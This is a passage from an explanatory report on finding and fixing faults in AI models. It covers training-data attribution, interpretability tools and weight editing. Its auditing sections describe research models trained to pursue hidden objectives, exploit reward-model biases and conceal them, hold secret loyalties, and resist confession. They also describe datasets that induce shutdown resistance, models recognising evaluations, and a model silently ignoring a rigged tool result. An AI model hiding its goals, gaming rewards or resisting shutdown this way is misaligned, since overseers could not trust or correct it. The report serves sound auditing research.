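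It still did not fix the problem. Removing more than a thousand of the most influential examples lowered the rate by only 5 points, because the remaining examples were enough to teach the behaviour. Training on a random 5 per cent of the examples, about 300, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. No small group of examples was responsible, unlike in Alice's case, where she had only five wrong labels to find.

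Deleting influential examples can also fail where rewriting them works. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied whether four models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They selected the 2.5 per cent of fine-tuning examples with the most influence on this behaviour. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their answers with refusals made the models decline much more often, and worked better than rewriting random examples. The ranking showed where new training would have the most effect, but it is weaker evidence that the original examples caused the behaviour.

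### Tracing a fault in preference data

Some of the strongest results come from preference data, in which each prompt has two answers and a label showing which is better. Developers often use these pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the better answer more likely relative to the other.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that develops and sells interpretability tools, examines a fault in the openly released model OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when they came with an instruction about format, such as a limit of 50 words. The researchers measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between complying answers and refusals. They then ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference in activity between the preferred and rejected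 answers matched that average. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63 per cent on 120 new prompts of the same kind, with no loss on three general benchmarks. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78 per cent but slightly lowered a mathematics score. At this scale, the method did better than a gradient-based method and an AI model that rated the answers' toxicity, although both did better than it at the smallest number of removals. Once the researchers had measured the difference in activity, ranking the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the AI model.

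This is fairly good evidence for the diagnosis. Engineers with information from inside the model could choose which pairs to remove more effectively than those who had only an AI model's toxicity ratings, at least when they removed many. But the fault was ordinary bad data, and a careful check of the labels could have caught many of these pairs before training, without any theory of how the model works.

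### Predicting what preference data will teach

Developers would rather find data that causes faults before they train on it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, which was discovered after its release. The data looked ordinary and had no obvious connection with honesty.

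Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes a way to estimate, before training, what a model will learn from preference data. The accompanying paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), explains the method. The researchers run both answers in each pair through the model and use a tool that separates its activity into features, which ideally correspond to recognisable concepts. They then look for features that appear more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones.

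For one feature, let u be +1 if it appears only in the preferred answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. The score for a group of similar pairs is

Δ = average u in the group − average u in the other pairs

Suppose a feature for praising the user averages 0.30 in answers about physics and 0.05 elsewhere. The difference, 0.25, is the feature's score, and it suggests that training will teach the model to flatter people who ask about physics. Subtracting the average elsewhere keeps a general pattern, such as preferred answers being longer, from appearing specific to physics.

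The researchers applied the method to Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs used to train Olmo 3. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the data and compared its answers before and after training. The predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how much different groups of features changed (R² = 0.9). A version that predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt did less well (R² = 0.58). Both tests used prompts from Dolci, so they don't show how accurate the predictions would be for users who make different requests.

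The method revealed several faults that a developer might not think to test for:

- complying with harmful requests presented as fiction
- adding invented web links to answers on sensitive subjects
- praising users who ask nonsensical questions about physics
- recognising which benchmark a question came from
- writing a peculiar kind of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

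Separate safety benchmarks confirmed that training on Dolci made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Subtracting a score for the unwanted behaviour from the reward improved refusals fairly consistently in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, while preserving much of the gain in general ability. The other four faults were harder to fix. The best intervention reduced each on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it was partial.

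Removing the apparent source of a fault did not always fix it either. After Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the fan-fiction examples, DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. They found far more similar stories in data from an earlier stage of Olmo's training, and suggest that other preference examples had strengthened a tendency learned at that stage.

Goodfire also reports that the method found and removed a deliberately planted fault, in which altered training data made a model mention goblins in about half its answers. But in the paper's experiment, the researchers built their detector from separate examples of the planted trait. This is good evidence that they could suppress a known trait, but not that they could discover an unknown one.

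Independent tests are particularly important because Goodfire is building the method into its commercial platform, Silico. Ai2 (2026), the institute that makes Dolci and Olmo, has published an approving account, but it repeats Goodfire's findings without adding a test. No outside group appears to have checked the predictions on another dataset.

A fair test of Goodfire's method would compare it with an AI model that simply reads the training data. Goodfire argues that such a model has to guess what another model will learn, while its own method measures this, but the announcement gives no figures for the comparison. Results from Ye and colleagues suggest that reading the data could be a serious alternative. They built 6,575 datasets that look ordinary but cause unwanted behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. In trials on 64 of these datasets, machine-learning researchers were right 63 per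 cent of the time when identifying a behaviour that the data would cause, and a leading AI model was right 86 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Chen and colleagues found AI models much weaker at a different forecasting task, so the result may depend heavily on how the question is put. The datasets from Ye and colleagues contain example answers to imitate, not preference pairs, but a version of Goodfire's method for such data could be tried on them.

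### Faults that attribution cannot reach

Attribution is less useful when a reward signal is at fault, because the signal can give a harmless example the wrong score. A list of the most influential outputs might have shown OpenAI that ChatGPT was learning from answers about goblins, but the company still had to find the reward that favoured them. Goodfire plans to extend its method to reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

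Very weak influences are also hard to act on. Suppose 100,000 examples each make flattery more common by 0.0001 percentage points, for a total of 10 points. Removing 1,000 of them would lower the rate by only about 0.1 points, which an engineer could easily mistake for an effect of the random seed. Bhalla and colleagues had a similar problem with general sycophancy. Their model was already sycophantic before DPO, and they found little preference data outside the physics examples that clearly encouraged it. Increasing the penalty for sycophancy barely reduced it and eventually harmed the model's other abilities.

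Finally, a fault may come from missing examples. If every cat in the training photographs sits on a carpet, attribution can show which photographs led a network to associate carpets with cats. Removing them would leave the network with fewer cats to learn from, and the training set would still lack a picture of a cat on another surface, such as grass.

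## Looking inside a model for the cause of a fault

Training data attribution can lead an engineer to the photographs of cats on carpets, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the carpet when it classifies a new picture. To find out, she could test the network on cats in other places or use interpretability to study its internal computations. If weak understanding of models does cause development and testing problems, engineers who can look inside a model should find causes that engineers who see only its outputs miss. Researchers have tested this by planting faults in models and seeing who can find them.

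### Probes, patching and sparse autoencoders

The main methods all start from activations, the numbers a network's neurons output for a particular input. Let h be the list of activations at one layer.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from h. The engineer might take 1,000 photographs labelled "carpet" or "grass", record h for each one, and fit the weights w and the constant b in

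score = w · h + b

so that carpets get positive scores and grass gets negative ones. The probe's accuracy on new photographs tells her whether the layer contains information about the surface, but not whether the network uses it. Suppose one neuron responds to the animal and another to the surface, and the next layer multiplies the second neuron's output by 0. A probe could identify the surface perfectly, even though the surface has no effect on the network's answer.

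Activation patching tests whether a part of the network affects the answer. The engineer runs the network on two inputs, copies the activations of one part from the first run into the second, and lets the network finish the second calculation. Suppose the network gives "cat" a score of 0.9 for a cat on a carpet and 0.3 for the same cat on grass. She copies the activations of ten neurons from the carpet run into the grass run, and the score rises to 0.75. The ten neurons therefore carry

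(0.75 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 75 per cent

of the difference. She now knows that the network relies on the surface and roughly where it does so, although this doesn't guarantee that she can edit the fault out.

Both methods require her to suspect the carpet first. A sparse autoencoder can help when she has no suspicion. It is a second network that rewrites h as a combination of features from a large dictionary:

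f = max(0, Wh + u)

ĥ = Vf + v

Here f lists how active each feature is, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from those features. Training on activations from many inputs sets W, u, V and v to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active at once. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose h is (3, 3) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two features can reconstruct h with an activity of 3 each, or 6 in total. The third can do so alone with an activity of about 4.2, so using it gives a lower loss. If both neurons respond to carpets, the third feature may correspond to "carpet".

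The engineer names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. If a carpet feature is highly active in the pictures the network gets wrong, she can use patching to test whether it causes the errors. OpenAI's researchers found the "toxic persona" feature this way. But a feature's name is the engineer's interpretation, and the dictionary may have no feature for the concept that matters.

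*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. One language model receives h and writes a short description, and another tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the first model to write descriptions that help the second rebuild h more accurately. In tests at Anthropic, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in activations.

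The descriptions are easy to read but often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that statements repeated at several nearby positions in the text were more likely to be true. They mainly use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then check by other methods.

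### Superposition and the dispute over neurons

An engineer would not need an autoencoder if each neuron had one recognisable function. Many researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons because neurons often seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation is superposition. If a network needs more concepts than it has neurons, it can give each concept its own pattern of activity across several of them. Suppose two neurons have to represent three surfaces:

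carpet = (1, 0), grass = (−0.5, 0.87), snow = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later neuron can detect carpet by taking the first neuron's output and replacing negative values with 0. Its own output is then 1 for carpet and 0 for grass or snow. The three concepts can share two neurons as long as they rarely occur together, but if a picture contains both carpet and grass, the later neuron's output drops to 0.5. An engineer who looked only at the first neuron would see its output change for all three surfaces.

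Mixed responses in a neuron do not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways they can arise. For instance, if two neurons represent carpet as (1, 1) and grass as (1, −1), both neurons respond to both surfaces, but they have room for both concepts and the two patterns don't interfere.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the evidence for superposition had been misread. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped to discover a circuit in which an image model seemed to store information about cars in its dog neurons. Re-examination showed that no later part of the network used that combination. Cammarata now thinks that most neurons that appear mixed developed through related steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain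 "iy".

Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, split each neuron into two halves, one for positive activations and one for negative. About 90 per cent of the halves had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used weaker tools on an older model and found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata acknowledges that the new figure depends on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included.

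In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the chosen experts' neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also described what each neuron does, and another model used these descriptions to tell text that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

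The comparison with random text is a fairly easy test. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" would rule out nearly every random passage, but this would not show whether the neuron also responds to Utah. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. The predicted activations repaired 73 per cent of the damage that replacing strong activations could have repaired.

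Other researchers have also found neurons more useful than expected. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., January 2026) had already reported that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), based on work done at Anthropic, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model activated on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote one of the Gospels. The prompts have little in common, but in both cases the neuron made the word "John" more likely.

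Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's general view but doesn't confirm the 90 per cent figure, since a neuron could contribute one concept on some inputs and an unrelated one on others. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an engineer could still interpret them even though no single neuron held the fact.

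The most detailed reply so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026). The group measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 series, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the original test had left one permanently active expert untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that expert's neurons, the share kept rose from 7.8 to about 18 per cent.

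These results are consistent with the claim that single neurons are readable, but they make it less useful, because an engineer still has a great deal to read if hundreds of thousands of neurons contribute to each word. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that the value of the descriptions depends on which texts the researchers used, and asks for tests on jailbreaks, nonsense and other unusual inputs. Those tests would be a good way to check whether the descriptions help engineers, because faults that ordinary tests miss often appear on such inputs.

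### Searching for planted faults

The best-known test of whether access to a model's internals helps people find a fault is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams that knew nothing about it to investigate. Three teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, attacks designed to provoke unusual behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, failed to find it. However, the three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so the game doesn't show how much the weights helped.

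Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how training produced the fault. The model was first trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. In a later experiment by other researchers, AI agents with a sparse autoencoder could discover the fault only if the autoencoder had been trained on the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data.

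To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both kinds of autoencoder on general text that did not include the documents. They then gave AI agents different combinations of tools and asked them for the root cause of the model's behaviour. Agents that could talk to the model and read its activations as text could find the cause without any training data, which had not been reliably possible with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any combination. They revealed individual biases, such as a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

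Searching the right data was also very effective. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often found the invented study almost immediately, and access to the activations gave them no further benefit. Agents that could search all the training data did worse. They mostly searched the later stages, where they expected to find the fault. Reading activations did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found, but it helped them explain what the behaviours had in common, which is perhaps more useful for repairing a model than for testing it.

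Testing a tool on a single model gives limited evidence of how well it works. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by training Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were also trained not to confess to it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make up to ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

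Every agent could chat with the model and change its system prompt. Some agents had extra tools that used only the model's outputs. One tool made the model continue raw text outside the chat format, another made it write the user's next message, and a third, called prefilling, supplied the first words of its answer. These tools did not help when the agent had to write every prompt itself, but they helped a lot when a second AI model generated a variety of prompts.

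| Tools given to the agent | Success rate, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

Honesty steering, one of five tools that used the model's internals, adds a pattern associated with honest answers to the model's activations. It made agents worse at finding the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that it sometimes produced false signs of misconduct, which agents then pursued.

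The other internal tools were better, but mainly on easy cases. On models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, while text completion with a helper reached 86.6 per cent. On models that had learned from example conversations, success rates were about 34 per cent with or without the internal tools. On models with stronger training against confession, tools that had helped elsewhere often made agents less successful.

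Internal tools did sometimes reveal behaviour that had not been found through conversation. One model subtly opposed AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to AI policy. A sparse autoencoder applied to general prompts listed features such as "AI governance and oversight", which led the agent to write questions that exposed the behaviour. A model's outputs could also provide clues. Another model gave only enthusiastic feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When an agent had this model write messages as a user, it wrote "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems", and the agent then discovered how the model treated such users.

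Output-based tools also depend on someone choosing good scenarios. The agents could read summaries from Petri, an automated auditor that held long conversations with each model based on 106 starting instructions. With these summaries, they found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But they found a preoccupation with animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern sabotage. Its overall success rate was 30.9 per cent.

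The comparison is somewhat unfair to the internal tools. The researchers gave the best output-based tools a helper that could follow the agent's hints, while several internal tools drew on 50 general prompts, which might never activate a narrow behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes failed to use good evidence from a tool. It often tried a useful tool only five to ten times before returning to conversation, and it had trouble picking the relevant features out of a long list. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might do better.

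Even so, AuditBench is strong evidence that access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a useful understanding of it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report a more promising method that compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also used neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so an engineer who already has labels may gain little from reading the neurons.

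### Causes found in production models

Researchers already know the cause of a fault they planted, but accidental faults matter more to developers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an accidental fault that Anthropic found while preparing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic.

In one conversation, the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The text descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian even before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They examined five conversations, each of which switched to a different language. The descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the answer began, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

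This suggested that the model was classifying the user as a speaker of another language on very weak evidence. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data, where someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers untranslated. They later found examples that matched this description.

This case supports the diagnosis well because information from inside the model led the researchers to a specific hypothesis about its training, which the data then supported. But nobody compared this approach with an investigation that used outputs alone. The model answered English questions in Russian, and its training data contained English questions with Russian answers, so an engineer could also have searched the data for prompts and answers in different languages. The descriptions gave the researchers a reason to look there and may have saved them from other searches.

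In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already calculated 491 before using the tool. They referred to deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers did not interpret the behaviour as planned, although the output alone could look like an attempt to deceive the user about the tool's result.

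They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another and the output. It showed that the earlier calculation influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. This affects how to repair the fault, because training a model to be more honest may not teach it to give more weight to its tools' results. An engineer could have tested part of the explanation from outside by giving the model sums too hard to do without the calculator.

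The same method can supplement tests when a model may recognise that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it to 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6 and counted how often the descriptions referred to an evaluation. The rate exceeded 5 per cent in ten evaluations, and in seven of those the model's output never mentioned being tested. The rate was 4 per cent on transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and both flagged conversations were about designing evaluations.

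The researchers could not directly observe whether the model had recognised a test, so they checked whether the measure changed as expected. The measure rose when they strengthened activity associated with being tested and fell when they weakened that activity. It also fell or stayed level when they made the prompts more realistic. However, the measure missed some cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model's written output mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer. They suggest that asking the model afterwards whether it had recognised the test might also work, though its answer could be dishonest.

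### Plausible explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability methods can likewise return plausible explanations for networks that have learned nothing.

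Researchers demonstrated this on an untrained version of BERT with random parameters. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for activity related to whether each review was positive or negative. Several patterns of activity had a statistically significant correlation with the answer, and a probe predicted the answer better than chance.

The correlations arise by chance. If an engineer tests 1,000 patterns of pure noise at the usual 5 per cent level, about 50 will look significant. A standard correction for the number of tests removes such results. The probe is a harder case, because even a random network passes on information about its input. The word "awful" produces different activations from "wonderful", so a probe can learn which activations go with bad reviews even though the network has not learned to recognise sentiment.

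More elaborate methods have the same weakness. Méloux and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in random transformers, and methods that intervene on a network's activity produced explanations of random networks. Features that look interpretable are therefore weak evidence that an engineer has found what the model learned in training.

Intervention can also support several explanations at once. Suppose a network's score for "cat" is the larger of two neurons' outputs, and both neurons output 1 for a carpet and 0 for grass. Switching off either neuron in the carpet run changes nothing, so an engineer might conclude that neither matters. But copying either neuron's carpet output into the grass run raises the score from 0 to 1, so a second engineer could conclude that the first neuron is responsible, and a third that the second is. All three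 engineers observed real results, but a repair based on any one of their conclusions would fail.

Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Their first remedy is to run the same analysis on a network with the same design and random weights. If a probe is 90 per cent accurate on the trained network and 75 per cent accurate on the random one, training can account for only the 15-point difference. Repeating the comparison with several random networks shows whether chance could explain it. If the trained network does better than all B of them, the p-value is

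1 / (B + 1)

so 20 random networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05. The comparison doesn't require anyone to retrain the model.

They also want researchers to report how much an explanation changes with the random seed, the data and the choices made in the analysis. When several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them, then look for interventions that could distinguish them. In the example with two neurons, switching off both at once would show that each serves as a backup for the other. A comparison with random networks would not show this, because the problem is that the trained network has more than one real pathway.

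Engineers may need an explanation only to be useful. Méloux and colleagues share this practical view, but argue that a test of usefulness also needs a baseline. AuditBench's baseline is an agent that can only chat, which makes its results more informative than a collection of convincing features. But AuditBench doesn't penalise false leads, since an agent can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. A tool that produced fewer guesses might be more useful to an engineer who has to investigate each one.

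A correct explanation of a model may still not answer the question its users care about. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) points out that such an explanation describes how the model makes its predictions, which may differ from how the world works. The exploration engineers who had to decide where to drill could have learned exactly which measurements raised a network's estimate and still not known whether those measurements had anything to do with the oil. This is less of a problem for an engineer looking for a fault, because she wants to understand the model itself.

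### Networks designed to be readable

Developers could also try to build networks that are easier to read in the first place. Anthropic tried this with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which replaces the simple function that each neuron normally applies to its total. If a layer's totals are x₁, x₂ and so on, neuron i outputs

xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ)

The fraction is close to 1 for a total much larger than the others and small for the rest. With totals of 4 and 1, the outputs are about 3.8 and 0.05. With four totals of 1, each output is 0.25. A concept concentrated in one neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over several neurons becomes weaker. This favors concentrating concepts during training.

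According to the summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, SoLU raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis from 35 to 60 per cent. The models performed worse until the researchers added a step that rescales the neurons' outputs. This step restored performance, but it may also have let the network recover weak signals spread over many neurons. SoLU may therefore have made some features easier to read and others harder.

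Cammarata reports a more favourable result for image models. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons easily interpretable. Other researchers had introduced these improvements to help deep networks learn, so in this case interpretability did not require sacrificing performance. Smaller versions of the network remained interpretable, but their neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

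## Repairing a trained model

An engineer who finds the cause of a fault still has to fix the fault without creating new ones. She can change the model's instructions, outputs, training data or weights.

### The main ways to repair a model

Suppose a bank's chatbot tells customers that they can earn £10,000 a year before paying income tax, but the correct figure is £12,000. The developer has five main options.

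| Repair | Cost | Reach | Risk of regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Minutes of work | Conversations that include the new instructions | Usually low, and easy to undo |
| Filter the outputs | Building and running the filter | Answers the filter recognises | Blocks some good answers |
| Retrain on corrected data | Up to a whole new training run | Every use of the model, if the data caused the fault | Unrelated behaviour may change, if only because of the seed |
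| Fine-tune | Much less than full retraining | Every use, though sometimes only questions like the examples | Changes can spread to other subjects |
| Alter chosen weights | Little computing power for a single edit | Every use, if the edit also works on rewordings | Other facts may change |

New instructions are often only a stopgap, such as OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to mention goblins. The developer could also have the chatbot look up the current tax rules and add them to the prompt. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) points out that such documents can be wrong and that a model can misinterpret them. Filters are harder to design than they sound, because one that blocks "£10,000" would also block a correct answer about a £10,000 loan and would miss "ten thousand pounds".

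Retraining can remove the fault at its source, but only if the developer can find the data that caused it. Fine-tuning on a few correct answers takes less computation, but according to *WARP* (2026), it does not guarantee that answers that were already right will stay right.

A simple sum shows why regressions matter so much. If a repair fixes a share r of a model's mistakes and breaks its answers on a share b of all inputs, then

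new accuracy = old accuracy + (1 − old accuracy) × r − b

If a model has 95 per cent accuracy, a repair that fixes a fifth of its mistakes adds 1 percentage point. That gain disappears if the repair also turns correct answers into wrong ones in 1 per cent of all cases. A more accurate model has fewer mistakes to fix, so it takes fewer regressions to cancel the gain from fixing the same share of them.

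### A comparison of 16 repair methods

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 automatic repair methods on five image classifiers with between 8 and 249 layers. Six methods retrained or fine-tuned the whole network, often on extra or specially selected pictures. Two repaired particular layers or sections, and eight searched for the neurons responsible for mistakes and changed their weights. The researchers used separate sets of pictures to make each repair, choose its best version and measure the result. Some earlier studies had used test pictures to make the repair, which can make a method look better than it is.

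| Part changed | Mistakes fixed | Relative change in accuracy | Pictures newly misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 14.8% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Chosen neurons | 7.3% | −1.01% | 1.72% |
| Chosen layers | 6.0% | −0.50% | 0.94% |

These are averages over somewhat different sets of networks, because half the methods worked on only some of the five. Of 63 combinations of method and network, only 11 fixed more than 5 per cent of the mistakes without lowering accuracy. Ten of those 11 changed the whole network.

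Accuracy alone can hide the damage a repair does. Editable Training fixed 36.5 per cent of the mistakes of a network that had been 65.5 per cent accurate, which is about 12.6 per cent of all the pictures. It also caused new mistakes on 12.4 per cent of the pictures, so accuracy hardly changed even though about a quarter of the network's answers had switched between right and wrong. Another method, GenMuNN, caused almost no new mistakes but fixed no existing ones on four of the five networks.

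The methods also worked better on small networks. Apricot trains 20 extra networks on different parts of the data and uses them to adjust the original weights. On the smallest network, it fixed more than 70 per cent of the mistakes in just under 14 hours. On a network with 69 layers, it fixed only 2.6 per cent, and on the largest network it lowered accuracy by more than 10 per cent.

Repairs also affected other properties. A method called HUDD raised one network's accuracy by about 5 per cent, but it consistently made networks easier to fool with adversarial examples. On a set of face photographs, one method improved a measure of fairness between racial groups by 34 per cent, while another worsened it by 44 per cent. In work by You et al., combining the predictions of the original and repaired networks could reduce such side effects. This requires running both networks and does not explain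 what causes the side effects.

Methods that tried to find the faulty neurons did worse, on average, than methods that retrained the whole network, which counts against a simple version of the diagnosis. But most of the neuron methods relied on rough statistical clues, such as which weights had a large effect on the loss, rather than an account of how the network reached its answer. The study also counted every misclassified picture as a fault. A network that gets a third of its pictures wrong probably does so for many reasons, so there may be no small group of faulty neurons to find.

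According to an interview study that You and colleagues cite, developers have not adopted these methods, partly because they doubt the published results and fear side effects. The research may also focus on the wrong faults. *A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems* (Nguyen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that debugging research had not addressed 70.3 per cent of the problems that developers described in interviews. Difficulty understanding models and their training was among the most common challenges, along with hard-to-use software frameworks and specialised data.

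### Editing one fact

Weight editing is a more precise repair for language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats part of a transformer layer as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. When the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", the key is a pattern of activity k that represents the Space Needle. The layer multiplies k by a table of weights W to produce the value, which carries what the model associates with the Space Needle, such as Seattle.

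To make the model answer "Paris" instead, the researchers first search for a value v that produces this answer. They then change W so that k leads to v:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

C is the covariance of the keys, estimated from Wikipedia text, and shows which patterns of activity are common. Of all the changes that map k to v, this one alters the values of ordinary keys least, measured by total squared error.

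Suppose W and C are both the identity, so every key starts out mapped to itself and u equals k. Let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then v − Wk = (−1, 1), and the new weights are

W′ = [0 0; 1 1]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The key (1, 0) now maps to (0, 1), as intended. But an unrelated key, (0.6, 0.8), once mapped to itself and now maps to (0, 1.4). The key (0, 1) doesn't change. In general, the edit changes the value of another key q by

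(v − Wk) × (uᵀq) / (uᵀk)

so with this C the side effect depends on how much the two keys overlap. The overlap is 0.6 for (0.6, 0.8) and 0 for (0, 1).

The covariance can protect common keys, but sometimes it makes an edit disturb rare ones more. If keys like (0.6, 0.8) are so common that C = [4.24 4.32; 4.32 6.76], then u becomes (0.676, −0.432). The same edit now moves (0.6, 0.8) only to about (0.51, 0.89), but it moves (0, 1) to (0.64, 0.36). A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which give it more room to keep keys apart, but it also stores many more facts.

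Overlap also predicts the side effects of edits in real models. Baser and colleagues give an example in which editing a political fact changes the model's answer about music. They took pairs of facts, measured how similar the model's internal activity was for the two facts in each pair, and then edited one of them. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between this similarity and the change in the model's output on the other fact was between 0.70 and 0.92. An older way of measuring similarity, which compares gradients, gave correlations between 0.31 and 0.69.

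An engineer could use this measure before an edit to choose which facts to check or protect. The result supports the diagnosis because information from inside the model helps predict what a repair will damage. But the correlations may be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers picked pairs that covered a wide range of side effects. The largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters.

### Repeated edits

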